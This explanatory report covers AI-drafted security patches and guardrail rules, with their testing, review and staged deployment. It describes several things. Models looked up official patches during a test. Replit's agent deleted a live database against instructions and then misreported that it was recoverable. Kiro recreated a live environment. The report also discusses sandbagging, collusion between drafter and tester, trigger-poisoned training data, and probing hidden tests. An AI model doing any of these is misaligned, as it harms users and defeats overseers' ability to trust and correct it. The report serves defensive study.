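1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on a large test of AI-written patches. The company, which makes a password manager, had ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. It chose hard cases, where the official fix had changed several parts of the code.

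Each model made 540 attempts at each vulnerability, or 6,480 attempts in all. In 400 of these, the model appeared to go looking for the official patch. The researchers excluded those attempts, because a model can't copy the answer when a vulnerability is new and nobody has fixed it. The remaining 6,080 patches turned out as follows:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
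| Fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

A patch in the second row might, for example, reject valid input along with the malicious input. That could be a serious fault in a program that thousands of companies use, even though the patch fixes the vulnerability.

When the researchers also gave the models correct information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%, but it fell to 15% when the information was incorrect. Correct information helped only a little, so the models' main difficulty may have been carrying out the fix rather than understanding what was wrong. Incorrect information lowered the share more than correct information raised it. This matters when one AI system passes its findings to another, as with the report to curl that suggested a patch that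 would have created the vulnerability the report described.

An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automated validation. About one attempt in four (26%) succeeded, so each clean patch cost roughly $10. Identifying the clean patch among the four costs more than generating them. In the full paper on the experiment, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet argue that a reviewer often needs to understand the code about as well as someone who could write the patch. Checking a patch for vulnerabilities like these may therefore take as much effort as writing one.

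### The dispute over 1Password's results

Critics have questioned how well the experiment represents normal use. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits. In some prompts, 1Password told the models to apply the wrong fix, and in some it prohibited testing. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings rather than the highest available. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the attack supplied with the vulnerability.

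That is far more than the 46% that 1Password counted as fixing the vulnerability, with or without side effects. The figures cover different sets of patches. They also measure different things, since a patch can block the supplied attack but leave another way in. The 86% figure is too optimistic for a company deciding whether to release a patch without review. But 26% is probably too pessimistic for a company whose engineers let the model test its work and give it sensible instructions, as 1Password has acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the models could do.

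The grades are also uncertain. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the results. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed, but this would have missed cases where both models made the same mistake.

Neither side is entirely independent. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a partnership with OpenAI in which the company's engineers and AI models proposed 64 code changes to open-source projects in the first week. The 1Password paper criticises two patches from that project. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) says that everyone who wrote the 1Password paper used to work for Trail of Bits, as Hussain did. Hussain also found arithmetic errors in the paper and says it overlooks earlier research.

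The experiment has no measured human success rate for comparison. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, makes this objection and points to two projects where the paper allows a check on human fixes. In both, the first human fix was defective. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that expert maintainers also get hard patches wrong.

Other research suggests that a model's success at patching depends heavily on the kind of vulnerability. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. A Gemini Flash model wrote the patches from a short prompt, with no chance to test its work, and only 24.8% were fully correct. The model fixed the problem in 45% of its patches for infinite loops, where a program never stops repeating a step, but in none of its patches for programs that failed to check their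 input properly. Stopping an infinite loop mainly requires understanding the code, while checking input also requires knowing what users may legitimately enter.

A stronger model with testing tools would probably do better on both kinds of fix. A company could still use the difference to decide where its engineers spend their time. It might let an AI system draft fixes for infinite loops with a light review, but have an engineer specify the valid inputs before the system drafts any fix that depends on them.

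### Rules that fit only the known attack

A drafter usually starts with a few examples of a threat, and the quickest way to stop those examples may be to write a rule that fits them too closely. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage customer accounts. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them by using curl to send a file called "customer-keys" to an outside address. The company asks an AI system to write a monitoring rule, and it could write either of these:

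- **Too narrow:** Raise an alarm if the agent runs curl with "customer-keys" in the command.
- **Sound:** Raise an alarm if the agent reads a file marked secret and later sends data to an address that isn't on the approved list.

The table shows how the two rules respond.

| What the agent does | Narrow rule | Sound rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sends "customer-keys" with curl | Alarm | Alarm |
| Sends the same file with another program | No alarm | Alarm |
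| Renames the file, then sends it with curl | No alarm | Alarm |
| Sends a different secret file | No alarm | Alarm |
| Reads a secret file, then sends a harmless order to a new supplier | No alarm | False alarm |

The narrow rule stops only one attack in four, but a reviewer who tests the rules with just the known attack and some ordinary work will prefer it, because it catches that attack and raises no false alarms. The sound rule raises a false alarm whenever the agent deals with a new supplier, and somebody has to keep the approved list up to date.

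SESG guards against narrow training data by applying each disguise to ten kinds of harm. An engineer can do something similar with a written rule by asking what the attacker could change while keeping the same goal. Here the attacker needs to get a secret out of the company, but doesn't need curl or a particular file name to do it.

### Fixes that block only the known input

Patches can be too narrow in the same way. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing a vulnerability blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, a set of tools for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the input, but an attacker might get past that with other characters that the patch missed. A proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted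 one that couldn't run dangerous commands.

A patch for the NSS flaw from the previous section could also be fragile. If it only made room on the list for a 23rd extension, it would stop the crash, but the flaw would return if a programmer added another extension and forgot to enlarge the list again. A sturdier patch would check for room before writing each entry.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar finding from October. An AI-written patch may prevent the crash without fixing the underlying bug, and benchmarks often fail to distinguish such a patch from a real fix. A patch that blocks only the known attack method can still be useful for a few days if attackers are already using that method. The danger is that the company marks the vulnerability as fixed and stops working on it.

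### Exceptions in broad rules

A rule can also be broad and still contain a gap. Suppose the sound rule raises false alarms every night because a backup program sends files to an outside storage company. The AI system adds an exception for any address containing the storage company's name. The false alarms stop, but an attacker can now register an address that includes the name and send secrets there without triggering the rule. The exception should have listed the storage company's exact addresses.

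Making an exception too wide is an easy mistake, so it would be attractive to an AI system that wanted to leave a way through. A reviewer can see that the exception is wide but can't tell from the text alone whether the system was careless or had a bad intention. In either case, the drafting system should list every exception separately, with the false alarm that led to it, and a person should approve each one.

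Exceptions are much harder to find in training examples. Suppose 20 of 4,000 examples are harmful requests that mention a safety audit, and all 20 are labeled "harmless". If those 20 are enough to influence the guardrail, it may let through other harmful requests that mention an audit. A person who read 100 randomly chosen examples would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 20. Someone who saw one would probably correct it as an isolated error. Searching the whole set for phrases that appear unusually often with one label would be a better check than reading a small sample.

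### Deliberate failure among ordinary failures

Sandbagging would be hard to notice in work that often fails anyway. Suppose an honest AI system leaves the vulnerability open in 50% of its hard patches. Another system has the same ability but deliberately spoils one in twenty of the patches it could have got right, so its failure rate is 52.5%. Engineers would have to grade more than 6,000 patches from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The second system could also sabotage only patches for the most important programs, where a few failures would do the most damage but barely change its overall failure rate.

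Collusion is possible wherever one AI system drafts and another approves, as in AutoSigma. But a bad rule could also get through because both models make the same mistake, for instance if they learned from the same public rules. The expert's complaint about the wrong port shows how this could happen. The program used port 2222 instead of 22, the usual port for remote logins, and a second model that also relied on the usual number would have approved the rule.

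A bad draft does no harm until someone releases it, so a company can let an AI system draft freely if the system can't release its own work. The company can even ask for several drafts and discard most of them. The people who confirm the threat should write down what the rule must cover and what it must leave alone before they see any draft. Otherwise they may judge the rule by the examples it was built to catch.

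## Testing

A draft rule or patch can look convincing and still be wrong, so a company has to test it before release. The test has to show that the update stops the known threat and its variants without blocking legitimate use. Testing legitimate use matters because a guardrail that blocked every request would stop every attack but make the product unusable.

The known threat is the easiest part to test. Testers resend the original request or rerun the input that crashed the program. Variants are harder to test because attackers can keep inventing them. If an updated guardrail catches 85 of 100 disguised requests, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is about 77% to 91%. That estimate applies only to disguises like the ones in the test.

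Tests of legitimate use need the most trials because the acceptable rate of false alarms is so low. Suppose the release gate requires that the guardrail block at most one harmless request in a thousand. If it blocks none of 1,000 harmless requests, its true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand. The testers would need about 3,000 harmless requests with none blocked to be 95% sure it meets the limit.

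### Running, writing and judging tests

An ordinary program can run existing tests and compare each result with the expected one. An AI system can safely start this program and read the output, as long as it can't change the tests or the record of results.

Writing a new test is riskier to hand over because the author has to decide what the right result is. In a billing system, for example, a test might log in as one customer, ask for another customer's invoice and pass only if the system refuses. If the author wrongly believes that all customers may see all invoices, the test will instead pass only if the system returns the invoice, which is a security flaw.

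AI systems often miss faults when they test code they have already seen. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write short programs, kept faulty ones and had the models write tests for them. The tests exposed 25% of the faults when the models worked only from the task description, but about 14% when they wrote the tests after the faulty code. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no difference. Most of the models were small, and the researchers left out the easiest faults, so stronger models would probably do better on ordinary code.

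According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a reason for the drop is that a model shown buggy code may write tests that require the buggy behaviour. Engineers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. For tests based on buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to how many bugs they caught. Even when coverage is high, someone therefore still needs to check the expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also concludes that people still need to do this.

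Engineers can also check the test used to verify a patch. It should fail on the vulnerable program and pass on a properly fixed one. The developer of CVE-Bench, a set of 20 real vulnerabilities in Python programs, checked security tests written by a Claude model this way. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports that five of the tests were still faulty because they accepted the maintainers' fix but rejected other valid ones. Correcting them raised the evaluated models' success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points.

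Checking whether a program crashed is trivial, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer would help an attacker requires reading it and can be very hard. A model can do most of this reading if people check a sample of its judgments, but it shouldn't be able to discard a failed test on its own. CVE-Bench shows that tests can be faulty, so a faulty test is sometimes the real reason for a failure. But an AI system could also wrongly blame the test to get its draft released. A person should therefore approve every change to a test that a draft has failed, and the company should set the release criteria before anyone sees the scores.

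### Wrong patches that pass every check

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) measures how often automated tests approve a bad patch. The team, based at Georgia Tech, tried ten configurations, each combining a model with an agent framework such as Claude Code or Copilot. The agents had to fix 63 crashes in 24 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities were artificial and came from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

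Each agent received the code, an input that crashed it and a log of the crash. The agent had up to three attempts to write a patch. After each one, a program applied the patch, compiled the code, ran the project's own tests and tried the crashing input again. If any step failed, the agent saw the error message before its next attempt. The researchers then reviewed all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them.

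| | Best configuration | Weakest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes fixed correctly | About 45 of 63 (71%) | About 36 of 63 (57%) |
| Wrong patches among those that passed every automated check | About 20% | About 40% |

Based on these rounded figures, about 56 of the best configuration's patches passed the automated checks, compared with about 60 of the weakest configuration's. A company choosing between the two by number of passes alone would have picked the weakest.

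The results are still better than a year earlier, when Claude Code with an older model fixed 33 of the same 63 crashes and about 38% of its passing patches were wrong. They are also much better than 1Password's results, partly because Team Atlanta didn't select for difficult cases and its agents could respond to failed tests. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once, so small differences between configurations could be due to chance.

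Reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed every check. The table shows what was wrong with them. Some patches appear in more than one row.

| Error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | The patch adds a missing check but then skips the rest of the function |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | The patch enlarges a block of memory instead of correcting the faulty calculation of its size |
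| Added too weak a check | 28 | The patch limits the size of a memory request, but the limit is still far too high |
| Trusted the wrong function or data type | 15 | The patch relies on a packet length that the attacker controls |
| Chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 | The patch restricts a dangerous feature that it should have disabled |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch is reasonable but imperfect |

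All 145 patches stopped the original crash, but they failed on variants or on legitimate use. For those cases, the automated checks could cover only what the projects' tests included. A team would have the same problem if it tested a guardrail update by rerunning only the attacks that prompted it.

Team Atlanta also tried generating several patches for each crash and having a model choose one. The model was told only that every candidate had passed the automated checks and might still be wrong. On crashes where at least one candidate was wrong, this method produced more correct patches than any single agent for most numbers of candidates from three to ten, and it never did worse than the best agent. Three candidates gave the best results on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably helping. The researchers think a clean fix stands out next to one with redundant checks or unrelated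 changes.

Choosing among candidate patches can't help when all of them are wrong, and the wrong patches were concentrated on some of the vulnerabilities. If the ten configurations had made their 145 mistakes independently and every vulnerability had been equally hard to fix, about 58 of the 63 would have had at least one wrong patch. Only 34 did, averaging more than four each. Some vulnerabilities are harder to fix than others, which is enough to make several agents fail on the same ones.

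### Programs that fail together

Engineers knew about this problem long before language models existed. In the 1980s, some proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the result most versions produced. If each of three versions failed once in 1,000 cases and the failures were independent, at least two would fail on the same case only about three times in a million.

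*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, all from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 trial cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

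Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program, and each shared fault that the researchers examined in their early analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The programmers made these mistakes independently, because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong.

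Knight and Leveson suggest that tests may also be less likely to catch shared faults, because ordinary debugging may catch a slip that only one programmer makes but miss a misconception that most programmers have. They caution that their result comes from one small program and doesn't mean that voting never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

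*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 models wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 trial cases. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the faulty versions drew the wrong circle around three points, and a few others differed from the reference because the specification was ambiguous.

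Using a different agent reduced the overlap only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those by the same agent and 55% of those by different agents failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad version, which the other two members of any group could outvote. Voting did little about shared mistakes. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times.

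### How often models share mistakes

An AI tester judges work more often than it votes on a program's output, but models that act as judges also make mistakes together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli used their majority view as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

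Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. With nine judges, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable differences over the meaning of a sentence, since the people who labelled the pairs often disagreed too.

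Questions with firmer answers show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

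People also share mistakes, but perhaps less often than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A company that replaces three human reviewers with three models could lose much of the benefit of having three. None of these studies measured security testing, where the correlations may be higher or lower.

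### Models that judge their own work

A tester might also favour a draft because it resembles the tester's own work, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had rated as about equally good. Eight models tended to prefer their own answers, nine tended to prefer others' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Models that were good at judging quality were not necessarily impartial. A company therefore can't assume that a model will be lenient with its own drafts, and would need to measure any leniency before correcting for it.

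How a company sets up the review may matter more. *Self-Attribution Bias* reports that models gave the same code patch a higher score if they judged it in the conversation where they had written it. The increase was largest for wrong patches. In a new conversation, the models scored a correct patch above a wrong one about 99% of the time. When they wrote and judged the patch in a single reply, this fell to 89%. In another setup, a model became five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code.

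Reviewing the patch in a new conversation is an easy way to avoid most of this bias. Simply telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect. A new conversation doesn't remove correlated errors, though, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge in every conversation.

### What gets through

Suppose an AI system drafts 100 patches and 20 are flawed. If the tester misses 10% of flaws, regardless of who made them, two flawed patches get through. If the tester shares the author's blind spots and misses 60% of these flaws, 12 get through.

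| | Independent tester | Tester with the author's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flaws missed | 10% | 60% |
| Flawed drafts approved | 2 | 12 |
| Sound drafts approved | 80 | 80 |
| Flawed share of approved drafts | 2.4% | 13% |

The 60% figure is invented but plausible. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, the second probe in a pair missed, on average, about 60% of the more accurate probe's mistakes. However, those probes were judging whether simple claims were true, which is very different from testing a patch.

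A company could easily believe it was in the first column when it was in the second. If engineers measured the tester on flaws planted by human experts, it might miss only 10% of them. They would then expect 2 flawed patches in every hundred drafts but get 12. To avoid this, they should measure the tester on the drafting system's own mistakes, such as past drafts that people later found to be wrong.

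In this example, a more independent tester helps more than a better author. If the author made 10 flaws instead of 20, the dependent tester would still miss six. The independent tester would miss only two of the original 20.

Collusion could produce the same numbers. A tester might notice 18 of the 20 flaws, report eight and deliberately approve the other ten. With the two it missed, 12 flawed patches would get through. The company would see the same approvals and, later, the same failures, so it couldn't tell from the totals whether the tester had overlooked the flaws or ignored them. A check that doesn't depend on the tester's judgement protects against both missed flaws and collusion.

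### Making the check more independent

Using a model from a different family is the easiest change, but it did little to reduce shared errors in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. Results varied much more between individual pairs. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the models and the subject, so a company should measure shared errors in the pair it plans to use. A different family may still be a useful precaution against collusion, which was less common in mixed groups in the quiz experiment.

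Testing against attacks that the drafting system has never seen provides stronger evidence that a patch works. CVE-Bench let models run a project's ordinary tests but hid the security tests until they had finished. One task involved a flaw in JupyterHub, a program that lets many people share a computing service. The program exempted certain requests from a security check. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file but removed the wrong exemption. Every ordinary test passed, and only the hidden test showed that the attack still worked. Across the benchmark, the best model fixed half of the vulnerabilities, though a limit of 20 steps ended some attempts too early.

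Hidden attacks lose value each time a draft fails and the system tries again. Suppose a bad draft has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the system can submit 20 different bad drafts, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The drafting model can use detailed error messages to work out what the hidden attacks are. To make this harder, a company can limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or a fail, and keep a separate set of attacks for the last draft. Attacks written by the drafting model may have the same gaps as its draft, so the attacks should come from someone else, such as a red team or the security staff who investigated the incident.

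Plain code works well for running these tests because it applies the same standard to every draft. But it can only check what the tests cover, as Team Atlanta's 145 wrong patches show. The tests also have to run where the drafting system can't access the answers. CVE-Bench's developer didn't give the models a general command line because agents on other benchmarks had used one to find reference solutions in a project's history.

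People can estimate how many flawed patches are getting through by reviewing a random sample of approved drafts. In the example above, a sample of 50 would contain about one flawed patch with the independent tester and six or seven with the dependent one. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two cases apart, if the reviewers can recognise the flaws. Reviewing a hard patch can take as much work as writing one, so the company has to give reviewers time to examine the code and not just the AI system's summary of it.

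Reviewers could find more flaws by concentrating on suspicious cases. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out claims that two models had wrongly accepted. In the 10% that it ranked as most suspicious, 31–48% of the claims were false, compared with 5–18% in a random selection. The classifier did much worse on subjects outside its training. A company could use a ranking like this for part of the review, but it would still need the random sample. Otherwise it couldn't fairly estimate how many flaws get through, and nobody would check the cases ranked as less suspicious.

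### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible case, whereas a test covers only the cases someone thought to try. An engineer writes a property in a precise mathematical language, such as "this program never writes past the end of the list". The AI system then writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step.

The checker can reject a faulty proof regardless of who wrote it or why, so the same AI system can write both the patch and the proof. A system could try to sabotage the work by not producing a proof, but the engineers would see that it was missing.

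Until recently, such proofs took experts so long to write that companies used them only for small, very important programs. AI agents can now write enormous ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician who led a human project with the same aim, confirms that the proof is complete.

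People can trust the result without reading the 13 million lines, but they need to trust the checker and confirm that the statement it checked is Fermat's Last Theorem. Confirming the statement is fairly easy because the theorem fits in one sentence and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

The right property for a piece of software is much harder to state. In NSS, for example, a connection with 23 extensions overflowed a list with room for 22. An engineer could ask for a proof that the patched program never writes past the end of the list, but a patch that refused every connection would satisfy this property. The engineer also has to require that the program still accepts every valid connection, and to define which connections are valid.

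Permission rules can have similar gaps. A company might prove that its AI agent never sends a file marked secret to an address outside the approved list, but the proof would not cover a secret that the agent copied into an unmarked file. An AI system can suggest properties to prove and look for cases they miss. If it also gave the final approval, it could choose a property that its flawed draft satisfies, so someone who understands what the safeguard is for has to approve the property.

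No one has a mathematical definition of a harmful request, so engineers can't prove that a guardrail blocks all of them. They could prove that every answer passes through the guardrail before reaching the user, and that the main model can't switch it off. They would still have to test whether the guardrail makes the right decisions.

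## Deployment

Deployment puts a tested update on the live system, where it can begin to protect users. It is also the first stage at which a mistake can reach every user at once. An AI system can do most of the work. Whether it should also decide when an update goes live depends on how urgently the company needs the update and how much harm a bad one could do before somebody stops it.

### How an update goes live

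Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a typical procedure for releasing software. Cloudflare runs a network that carries and filters traffic for many of the world's websites. Before a release, the team responsible writes down which measurements would show success or failure, how fast the rollout should go, and what to do if it fails. The update then goes through four steps:

1. It passes the release gate.
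2. Cloudflare's own employees use it.
3. A growing percentage of customers receive it, starting with those on the free plan.
4. At every step, a program compares the measurements with the team's limits and restores the old version if something looks wrong.

A staged rollout like this works well against obvious failures. If an update crashes every machine it reaches, stopping it at 1% of machines prevents 99% of the crashes.

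It works much less well against missed attacks. The guardrail in the first section screened 100,000 requests a day, including 100 attacks. In a 1% trial, a new version would see about 1,000 requests and one attack a day. If it wrongly blocked 5% of harmless requests, it would block about 50 on the first day, and engineers would see the jump. If its recall had dropped from 90% to 60%, one extra attack would get through roughly every three days, and none of the measurements would show it. Engineers can send known attacks through the trial version to confirm that it behaves as it did in testing, but they can't rely on live traffic to reveal a loss of recall.

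### The case for speed

Google's threat researchers had suspected that attackers were using AI to work out what flaw a patch fixed, and on 16 November 2026 they reported a confirmed case in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). Russian-speaking attackers had built a framework of AI agents that turned newly published patches for common software into working attacks and launched them, with no human involved at any stage, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The victims seem to have been mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education.

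Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. Google's researchers think using AI on published patches may be more efficient for attackers than searching for unknown flaws.

Riley also reports that security researchers used language models to write working attacks within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. Many AI-written attacks fail, however. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days of two patches for the programming language PHP in October, and most of them didn't work.

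The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Organisations take far longer to install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches gives a median of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The two medians probably differ because the companies measured different things. According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations that Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38%.

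These figures support faster patching, but they are a weak argument for skipping the staged rollout. A one-day rollout would add only about 2% to a 43-day delay. Most of the delay comes from having more patches than people can deal with. An AI system could shorten the delay without the authority to release anything, by finding every machine that runs the affected program, trying the patch on copies of those machines and preparing the installation.

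A company that runs a guardrail on its own servers can update every user at once, and it doesn't publish a patch that attackers could study. But attackers may already be using the jailbreak the update is meant to stop, so each hour of delay can still do harm.

### Security updates that caused outages

Three large outages show what can happen when a security update reaches everyone at once.

| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 |
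|---|---|---|---|
| Change | New rules for detecting attacks on Windows computers | Automatic update to data for detecting bots | Switching off a test tool during work on a new vulnerability |
| Scale | More than 8 million computers crashed | Most of the network's core traffic failed | 28% of the network's web traffic failed |
| Duration | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days | About three hours for most traffic, nearly six for everything | 25 minutes |
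| Main missing safeguard | Staged rollout for rules | Staged rollout for data files | Staged rollout for settings |

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside the operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of detection rule could check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. This caused no trouble at first because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value there, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read past the end of its list.

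The rule had passed an automatic check because the checking program, like the rule, expected 21 pieces of information. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st place, as did several rules that CrowdStrike had already released successfully. Those releases made the new type of rule look safe without testing the part that failed.

The faulty update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. About 99% were back online by 29 July.

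Cloudflare's November outage began with a file that helps a model tell bots from people. A program regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network. The file normally had about 60 entries, but a change to database permissions filled it with duplicates, and the software that read it failed because there were more than 200 (Cloudflare, 2025).

Engineers can roll back quickly only once they know which change to reverse. An automated test detected the problem within three minutes, but the team at first suspected an attack and took more than two hours to start restoring the old file. The database change had reached only some machines, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing.

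Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, which gave every visitor a bot score of zero instead of crashing. Websites that blocked bots therefore also blocked large numbers of real people, a failure that was harder to notice than a crash would have been.

In December 2025, Cloudflare made two changes while trying to protect its customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers released the first change gradually and noticed that an internal test tool couldn't handle it. They didn't need the tool at the time, so the second change switched it off, using a system that updates every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before, and it exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years.

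Cloudflare released its software in stages but exempted settings and data files so that it could respond quickly to attacks. It later concluded that near-instant changes are useful but rarely necessary. A mistake in a guardrail's policy text or a list of approved addresses can do as much damage as a faulty program. A company that maintains AI safeguards could still be tempted to exempt both from staged release, because they look like data rather than software.

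Cloudflare (2026) reports that most of its internal settings now go out in stages too. If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, the bot detector lets traffic through unchecked, because Cloudflare considers that better than taking websites offline. A company might make the same choice for a shopping assistant's politeness filter. But if the guardrail against help with biological weapons fails, the main model should stop answering such requests until the guardrail works again. A person should choose between these responses before anything fails.

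Automating more of the process can also introduce new faults. In February 2026, Cloudflare caused an outage when it tried to automate the manual job of removing customers' internet addresses from one of its services. Cloudflare says the change was part of the programme to make deployment safer.

### AI agents with access to live systems

Ordinary software and human decisions caused those outages. AI agents have since caused some of their own.

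In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro change a live system and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment.

Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames a wrongly configured role that gave the engineer, and therefore Kiro, broader permissions than intended. It argues that any other tool or a manual action could have had the same result, and says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in a single region. Amazon may be right that a person could have made the same mistake, but on either account the agent could delete something it should have had no permission to delete. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

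In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives, after he told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones. The agent could disregard Lemkin's instruction, but a permission rule would have blocked the deletion. The case also shows that people shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of whether a mistake is reversible.

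Companies can avoid much of this risk by letting an AI system prepare a release without giving it the authority to make one. Preparation includes assembling the update, listing the systems it affects, proposing the stages of the rollout and getting the old version ready in case of trouble. The authority to release can be a digital key that the AI system has no access to:

1. The test system computes a fingerprint of the version that passed. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the update.
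2. A person, or a fixed program that applies the release gate, signs the fingerprint with the key.
3. The release system installs only updates with a signed fingerprint, and no faster than the approved plan allows.

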